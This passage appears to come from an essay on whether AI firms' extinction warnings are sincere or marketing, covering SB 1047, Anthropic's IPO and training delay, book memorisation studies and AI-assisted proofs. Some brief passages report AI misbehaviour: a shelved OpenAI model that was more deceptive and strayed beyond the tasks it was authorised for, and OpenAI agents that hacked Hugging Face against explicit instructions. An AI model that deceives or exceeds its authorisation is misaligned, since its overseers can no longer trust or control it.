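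OpenAI had no language model on sale when it held back GPT-2, so it was hardly trying to win customers. But it did need investors. It set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI also gave up little by holding back a model that earned nothing. The episode could reflect sincere caution or hype, and it is a weak precedent for extinction warnings because OpenAI was worried about fake text.

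On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement appeared with his signature, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke licences. The request committed OpenAI to nothing, since Congress was not about to pass such a law. The following week Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, which European lawmakers were then drafting. He withdrew the remark two days later. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

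Praising regulation and then resisting actual rules fits the marketing argument, but Altman was talking about the danger before he had anything to sell. In 2016, when OpenAI was less than a year old, he listed "A.I. that attacks us" among the ways he and his friends imagined the world ending, according to Techdirt. He may have been frightened all along and still put the company first when a rule threatened it.

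### Who supported SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose violations led to a catastrophe.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Anthropic declined to support the first version and asked legislators to drop a planned regulator and limit the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk,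 who owned the AI company xAI, and a group of Hollywood creators supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

SB 1047 is a better test than most because it would have bound every large developer at once, so a company could not object that a less careful rival would overtake it. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement fifteen months earlier, but their companies fought the most prominent American bill on the subject. A federal law might have been better, but none was close to passing. The companies' opposition strongly supports the marketing argument, or at least the view that their alarm gave way to commercial interest.

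Meta's opposition to the bill was consistent with the views of its chief AI scientist, who had always ridiculed extinction warnings. Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret. It helped weaken the bill and then gave it lukewarm support, which a company that only wanted publicity had no need to do. Musk's support fits sincere alarm, though he was also suing OpenAI and may not have minded that the bill would burden it.

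Companies continued to differ over binding rules, which suggests that the industry has no single motive. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws (Edwards 2025, *In 10 years, all bets are off*). Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was meanwhile an early backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state AI laws. In *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) describes AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation and then complained that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

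### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme named Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The announcement closely fit the suspicion that AI companies use danger as a sales technique, because it presented the product as too powerful for most people to have.

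One way to test that suspicion is to check whether Anthropic exaggerated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws. So Anthropic had not invented the danger, though part of its claim was uncertain. An outside review cannot show why the company chose to publicise the danger.

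On 9 June, two months after the restriction, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Cynics will say that the restriction was marketing for the launch. Anthropic's defenders can answer that the delay gave organisations time to repair their software, and that a model with safeguards is a different product from one without. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model, but it also received a great deal of attention. The restriction also doesn't imply that Anthropic fears extinction, since any software company might hold back a tool that would help hackers.

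The timing in June supports the critics more. On 10 June, the day after the launch, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described a new essay in which Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks including loss of control. Anthropic also published a report that month on AI systems improving themselves beyond human control. But leading companies now release models so often that a warning in almost any month would fall near a launch.

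OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra looks less like publicity. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had dropped the model's planned October release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

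Disclosing that a model lies would be an odd way for OpenAI to advertise its power, because businesses would not want such software handling their accounts. The decision to shelve the model is good evidence that the company sometimes accepts a setback when its tests go badly. But a model that lies is also a defective product, so OpenAI could have shelved it without any concern for human survival. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

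### What the commercials sell

Companies' commercials also show what they think will sell. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they sell entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In his examples, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. Mother Jones (2026) noted that nobody uses a phone or computer in OpenAI's newer commercials. People go about their activities, and the chatbot's help is invisible.

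An article from the Wisconsin School of Business suggests a reason. In it, marketing specialist Seitz says Americans are more anxious about AI than people in any other country. Seitz praises a Google commercial in which a mother shows her child what their future home could look like, because the AI does something new instead of taking over a person's job.

In their commercials, AI companies try to make AI seem harmless and familiar. This is some evidence against the claim that warnings of doom help sell AI, since some company would presumably have used fear in a commercial if it attracted ordinary customers.

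Serazio does not think his finding contradicts the marketing argument. He thinks companies have to make an unpopular technology feel authentic enough for family life, while the warnings make it seem powerful enough to justify its price. The two messages could work together this way, but if a soothing message and a terrifying one both count as selling, it is hard to imagine a message that would not. The argument is easier to test if it is narrowed to the claim that companies aim the warnings at investors and governments. A share offering might settle whether they do, but television commercials for chatbots can't.

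### Anthropic's share offering and the six-week delay

In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. In it, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

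An extinction warning in a document that sells shares does not prove the critics right, because American companies have to disclose serious risks to investors, who can sue over any that are left out. Lawyers therefore list every risk they can think of. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and poses no obvious extinction risk, used 50,400 words to list its risks. Nor does the warning show that a company is frightened, since careful lawyers would include it either way.

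Investors were not put off, and the offering raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record. The shares began trading on 19 November. In September, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) had argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern was genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic was then preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

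Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his argument that six weeks is "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic could have used this time and labour to develop products.

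Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning and closed 15.9% higher. Investors may have taken the danger as a sign of power, as the marketing argument says, but the rise could have had other causes. On the same day, the company disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, and rumours about this had circulated all weekend. Prices of newly listed shares also swing a lot. Even if the delay caused the rise, investors may have been pleased that a disaster or a lawsuit had become less likely.

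The rise in the share price weakens the delay as proof that Anthropic made a sacrifice. The company may have lost six weeks, but its shareholders were richer that evening. A delay announced before the offering would have been more convincing, because buyers could have responded by paying less for the shares.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that also proposed a law. The essay lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and control of the overall pace. The government could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Amodei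 rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits the day the essay appeared.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve itself. He objected that it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would not work for the many small models businesses adapt for their own use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). For example, a hypothetical $5 million audit would cost 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and half of revenue for one that earns $10 million.

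Sacks thinks the warnings help AI companies obtain favourable rules, whereas the usual marketing argument, which Serazio makes, is that they help sell the technology. Sacks is also on the opposite side of politics from most creators who complain about the warnings. But people who want strict regulation worry about regulatory capture too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

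Whether Sacks is right depends on whom the law would cover. Amodei is writing about frontier companies, and a good law could exempt a firm that adapts a small model for an insurer. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter. Some of Amodei's likely allies would therefore want the law to cover small models too, so Sacks's worry has some basis. Sacks also has his own interests as a venture capitalist. In 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users, he announced that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", but later events went against him.

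Karpf's version of the complaint is that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the tests and audits that Anthropic already does. That is true, but a company that sincerely believed in audits would also adopt them first and ask others to follow. Karpf is more persuasive about the evaluators. He asks who would pay them, and predicts that poorly paid ones will soon apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to watch. He says bank supervisors can do similar work because the government backs them. In November, Amodei accepted part of this point by proposing to make the evaluators compulsory.

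The waiting period would probably hurt Anthropic most. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI itself. The proposed rule would slow this AI-assisted improvement. But it would also slow Anthropic's competitors, and a leading company may welcome a rule that holds everyone to the same pace. Anthropic says it will try a 14-day waiting period on its own, far shorter than the one it wants the law to require. A company afraid of losing its lead would choose a shorter period whether or not it cared about safety.

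So far, AI companies have risked little by asking for a law, because Congress has not been close to passing one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Politicians had become impatient with AI executives in general by October, when *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers saw them as a political liability. If the companies are warning people to win the government's favour, they are having little success.

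### Newport's complaint about "doom trolling"

In June 2026, Cal Newport, the computer scientist who compared AI companies to a carmaker announcing that its trucks might catch fire, called their warnings about their own products "doom trolling", first in a New York Times essay and then on his own site. He said Anthropic's report on self-improving AI was the last straw.

Newport argues that if AI companies believe their products might destroy the economy or humanity, the only moral response is to stop at once and devote everything they have to stopping the other companies. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He finds their conduct equally monstrous in either case, and wants them to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, who explain the benefits and justify the downsides.

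Newport is right that the warnings themselves hurt anxious people who can do nothing about them. One of his readers, just entering adulthood, wrote of wanting a quiet life of art, travel and model trains. But the dilemma leaves out Anthropic's actual position. Amodei says that a careful company at the front can push others to adopt its safety practices, and that the world is safer with such a company in the race than without it. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

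This position could be sincere, but it is also very convenient. It gives a company that fears AI a reason to build the best models and stay in front, which a greedy company would do anyway. Observers therefore can't learn much about Anthropic's motives from the fact that it keeps building. Its response to a proposed rule that would also restrain its rivals is better evidence, because it could then no longer use less careful companies as an excuse.

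### People who had nothing to sell

Some people who warn of extinction don't run companies, and a few have made sacrifices to speak out. Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. Those shares would have vested in about early November, shortly before the record-breaking stock market launch.

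His line that the warning was "not a marketing stunt" proves nothing by itself, since a marketer would say the same. The lost shares are better evidence, although Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He could still profit if alarm raises the value of every AI company. But he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary, which would be unlikely to support OpenAI's share price. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters.

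The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, so he had evidently planned the publicity. This shows that he wanted people to hear the warning, but not that he was selling anything. Coxon told Mills that he had never seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that he feared what competition would make it do later. His resignation is good evidence that he was afraid, though he did not reveal any hidden disaster at the company.

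Daniel Kokotajlo took a bigger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept the shares. Geoffrey Hinton gave up an influential job at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Lichtenberg records that Hinton put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products", but joined Anthropic, another AI company, the same month.

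University researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell don't sell chatbots, though they do have reputations, research grants and books to think about. Safety advocates' behavior when AI seemed to be disappointing people is more revealing. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, conducted after GPT-5's poor reception in 2025. Most of those asked about it said that dangerous AI now looked slightly further off than they had thought. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. People trying to make AI sound powerful would be unlikely to say this, and the interviewees continued to warn about AI.

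The sincerity of these people does not clear the executives, whose motives are what most creators are complaining about.

### Evidence from private conversations

Executives know that people are watching their public conduct, so what they say in private should be a better guide to their motives. In one of his posts, which paddo quotes, Coxon wrote that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but "express fear privately". If the warnings were marketing, executives should do the opposite and sound more frightened in public than among themselves.

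Coxon is a single witness, but a few documents support the same conclusion. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made the email public. Altman had no AI product or company to promote when he wrote it. The email suggests that the worry was real, and also supports Seymour's point that the danger served as a reason to build AI.

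Even if executives privately fear the technology, that would not show they can be trusted with it, and many safety advocates don't trust them. Days before Anthropic's listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop training stronger models entirely, according to VandeHei and Allen. A bill containing Amodei's waiting period would test the companies better than another essay, because their lobbyists would have to support or oppose it.

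## What measurements show about copying and new work by AI models

Someone who calls AI an overhyped plagiarism machine, to extend Gilligan's phrase, is claiming that models copy and that they can do less than companies say. Researchers have tested both claims, with different results. Some models can reproduce a whole novel almost word for word, and some have helped solve problems that experts had failed to solve.

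### How researchers measure memorisation

If a model has memorised a passage, it can continue the passage word for word from the opening. With a commercial chatbot, outsiders can only type in an opening and see what comes back. They can learn more from an open-weight model, whose weights are public, because they can run it themselves and see the probability it gives to each possible next token. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test individual books for memorisation.

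They took a stretch of 100 tokens from a book and gave the model the first 50. They then looked up the probability it gave to the correct 51st token, added that token to the text, looked up the probability of the correct 52nd, and so on. Multiplying the 50 results gives the chance that the model would write the rest of the passage exactly:

p = p₅₁ × p₅₂ × … × p₁₀₀

The product is tiny unless every token's probability is close to 100%. If each of the 50 correct tokens had a 90% probability, the product would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the product was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They then moved ten characters along and repeated the test until the end of the book. This produced about 27,000 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby*.

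A good model might guess some passages without having seen them, so they also tested books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting training data for its Llama models. In one of these, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage had even a one in a quadrillion chance of being reproduced, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. So lucky guessing can't explain the other books' high scores.

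### From *Harry Potter* to *Sandman Slim*

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a file-shared collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They chose half at random. The other half included famous books, obscure ones and works by the writers who sued Meta.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. No model had memorised as much as 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named author in the case against Meta.

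The table shows how much of each book three models would continue word for word with at least the stated probability. Their developers trained all three on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1% chance | *Harry Potter*, 50% chance | *Sandman Slim*, 1% chance | *Sandman Slim*, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
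| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

A developer can train a model on a book without the model memorising it. Models generally memorise more when they are larger and when their training data contain the same text many times, as happens with books widely quoted online. A model is less likely to copy an obscure novelist than J. K. Rowling, though its developer may have used both writers' books without asking.

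In an extreme test, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it keep writing. Their program supplied the chapter headings, but otherwise the model had only its own output to continue from. It produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter*.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from across Books3, so a company could truthfully call memorisation rare while distributing a model that contains *1984*. The measurements probably miss some memorised text. When the researchers gave the same model 800 tokens of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* at a time instead of 50, the share they could extract rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

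Commercial models memorise books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes how researchers extracted long parts of copyrighted books from four of them.

Some figures in circulation are much less reliable. A 2026 paper called *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of texts. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains why that figure is unsound. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* counted any match of five consecutive words, whereas researchers normally require about 37. It also pooled 100 attempts at every excerpt, so the models produced roughly 100 times as much text as the book and had more chances to match a common phrase by accident. The prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages,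 which may have given away some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some of which run to hundreds of words, are real copying. People considering lawsuits had been asking Cooper about the paper, and creators who quote the 90% figure in court risk losing an argument that better evidence could have supported.

### What "plagiarism" covers

Plagiarism usually means presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own. A person who publishes a page that a model has memorised is in effect plagiarising, even if they don't know its source. So "plagiarism machine" is a fair description for some models and some books.

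Copyright protects an author's particular expression, not their style, and people have always imitated style in parodies and pastiches. Learning general patterns, such as how to punctuate dialogue or build suspense, is not plagiarism by any ordinary definition, because every writer does it. A creator can still object to a company using a book to teach a model these patterns without permission, but that is not a complaint about plagiarism.

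Plagiarism includes taking someone's ideas, which copyright does not protect. A scientist who rewrites a colleague's unpublished discovery in new words and takes the credit has plagiarised it. Searching for matching text, as Cooper and colleagues did, would not detect this kind of plagiarism.

### What readers chose when they didn't know the author

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested whether AI could imitate literary authors well enough to compete with trained writers. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini got the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed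 account of what the excerpt should contain.

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the writers had based their imitations on. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees compared unlabeled pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose the one that was better written or closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

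When the chatbots had only the instructions, the writers strongly preferred the human excerpts. General readers had no clear preference on style and already favoured AI on quality. After fine-tuning, the writers also favoured the AI excerpts. The table gives the estimated chance that a reader would choose the fine-tuned model's excerpt over the human one.

| Readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
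|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 80% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues checked the fine-tuned models' excerpts for verbatim text from the authors' books and found none. Fine-tuning seems to have helped partly by removing clichés and other habits of AI prose. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the ordinary chatbots' excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned models'.

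The experiment has limits. The models were given the events of each excerpt, so it did not test whether they could invent a good story. A 450-word excerpt can't show whether a model can keep a whole novel coherent, which Wendig doubted. The human competitors were talented early-career writers imitating other authors, so the experiment did not compare AI with Atwood writing as herself. General readers often disagreed about which excerpt was better. However, the models were old, and current ones may do better.

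Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a later New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones, a much narrower margin but from a far larger group.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes a similar comparison with the same 28 writers and 131 general readers. The writers preferred human work 82.7% of the time when the models had only instructions, but AI work 62% of the time after fine-tuning. Because the design and the writers were the same, this is not independent confirmation. The paper mainly adds interviews with 21 of the writers, who learned that they had preferred AI excerpts. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their own expertise. They also began to value writing for its process and intention instead of its polish,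 which is close to Chiang's view of art.

These experiments make it hard to maintain that AI prose is always worthless. But they also support creators' claim that the ability comes from their work, because the trained writers came to prefer AI only after the researchers had fine-tuned it on the authors' own books. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, while the writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 does not include the work of turning the raw text into a book.

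### A proof and an attack that nobody had written before

A passage in Atwood's style is still an imitation, so previously unsolved problems are a better test of whether AI can do anything new.

Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeta function is a formula closely tied to the prime numbers, and the hypothesis puts a tight limit on how irregularly the primes can be spread.

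The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that further computer checks confirmed it. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the right one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians wrote such a statement for Lean's library before anyone had a proof.

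Llama can recite *Harry Potter* because Meta trained it on the book, but Claude could not have retrieved the proof from its training data, because no proof existed. The new proof relies on published definitions and theorems, as any proof does, but Alpöge and Claude had to work out which to use and supply all the missing steps. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

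Four months earlier, AI had helped to find a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) that an international team had designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview, the model the company had restricted in April, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

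Each extra bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, and HAWK's designers confirmed it and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real messages.

Retrieval is a poor explanation here too, because experts had spent two years looking for weaknesses of this kind and would presumably have noticed a published attack. The researcher's prompts, which Willison (2026) quotes, also suggest that nobody gave the model the answer, since they contain encouragement but no mathematics. In one, the researcher complains that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The attack was new, though the model needed a person to choose the target and keep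 encouraging it.

### Scientists with the creators' complaint

A model might also draw on unpublished work that its users have typed into it. Two groups of researchers raised this possibility in September 2026, and their complaints sound a lot like those of artists and writers.

On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that the model had searched the DNA of bacteria-infecting viruses and come across a previously unknown set of enzymes, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. About 950 copies of Claude took part in the work, and nobody yet knew what the enzymes did.

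Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. The team had been studying the enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

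Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. According to Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), he thought it more likely that people had done more to guide the search than the company suggested. If he is right, Anthropic exaggerated how independently Claude had worked, which supports the charge of hype more than that of theft. Two groups can also find the same pattern in DNA databases without copying each other.

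Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had a dispute with OpenAI over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations can "blow up" under a smooth outside force, meaning the speed they predict becomes infinite. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who was working with him in a private capacity, had used the same unusual strategy to prove a similar result for the Euler equations, a simpler version that leaves out viscosity. Buckmaster had put drafts of their work into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

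Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those drafts and got no answer. He stressed that he didn't know and was not accusing anyone. He credited the strategy to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and said almost nobody else was using it.

OpenAI denied that its staff or agents had seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it was public. But *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company said it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. OpenAI later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. The pair reached their Euler result on 15 August, so this would rule out influence from their most important work, but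 not from earlier drafts. Sam Altman said the two approaches appeared to be different, which Buckmaster disputes.

But OpenAI could benefit from other people's work even without the drafts. Altman admitted that the company had started work after hearing a rumour that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. A rival that knows a problem has probably been solved has more reason to spend millions of dollars on it. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may now stop "sharing any promising research directions". On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification and proper credit, according to *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026).

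Like most artists, Mestre and Buckmaster can't check what happened to their work, because the companies don't release their training records or the models' weights. Even with the weights, a test for matching text would not show whether a model had picked up an idea. But unlike illustrators whose pictures developers collected from the web without their agreement, the scientists chose to type their work into a company's product, and its terms of use may have allowed training.

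Even if Buckmaster's drafts had helped OpenAI's model, the model would still have gone beyond them, because he and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem and OpenAI's agents solved the harder Navier–Stokes one. A company can use people's work without credit and build something very capable with it, so creators can admit that AI can do new things without weakening their complaint.

These achievements refute the idea that AI can't do anything difficult and original, which is one reason for dismissing the extinction warnings. They don't prove that AI could cause human extinction, because a system can prove a theorem without having any goal beyond the proof and without resisting being switched off. The ability to break codes is more worrying because a system trying to escape human control could use it, but the model that broke HAWK had to be persuaded to try. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging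 Face are more relevant to the danger because they ignored explicit instructions.

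## How the public responds to extinction warnings and to present harms

If the distraction argument is right, people who hear extinction warnings should worry less about the harm AI does now. They should also come away with a higher opinion of what AI can do if the charge of criti-hype is right. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on Americans who take surveys online. All the samples are of the public and not of creators, who have more at stake than most people and often have firmer opinions about AI companies.

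### What polls find

In June 2026, 52% of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 people, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the concerned share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since. The pause letter and the extinction statement appeared between those two surveys, but ChatGPT, released only weeks before the first, was also spreading then, so the rise could be a response to the product, the warnings or both. The June survey was too early to show any effect of Coxon's post in September.

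Pew's question doesn't cover what people are concerned about. Many are probably concerned about work, since Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that worry about job losses is rising.

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants to turn concern about AI into political pressure, asked about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland about particular dangers from AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. It also reports that around 60% of people in various polls, including Seismic's, are concerned about losing control of AI. The ranking that people sometimes cite from Seismic as evidence that the public worries least about existential risk comes from a separate test of campaign messages.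 When pollsters ask directly, about as many people say they are worried about losing control of AI as about its effect on jobs.

The public may not think much about the risks of AI. Seismic's respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out in May 2023, but even then they were rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that search figures are volatile. Still, a present harm led people to look up regulation and the extinction statement did not, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument implies.

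The marketing argument raises a different question about whether people believe the companies' warnings. Two polls measured something close to this. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in an earlier Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February, 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it. In Seismic's poll, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

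Neither question measures whether people think the warnings are sincere. Someone who distrusts OpenAI might dismiss its warnings as a sales pitch, or might think the danger must be real if even OpenAI admits it. A pollster would have to ask about the warnings themselves to find out which reaction is more common.

### The Future of Life Institute's paired statements

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, also commissions polls. Its *New Poll* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The survey tested the principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Institute supports.

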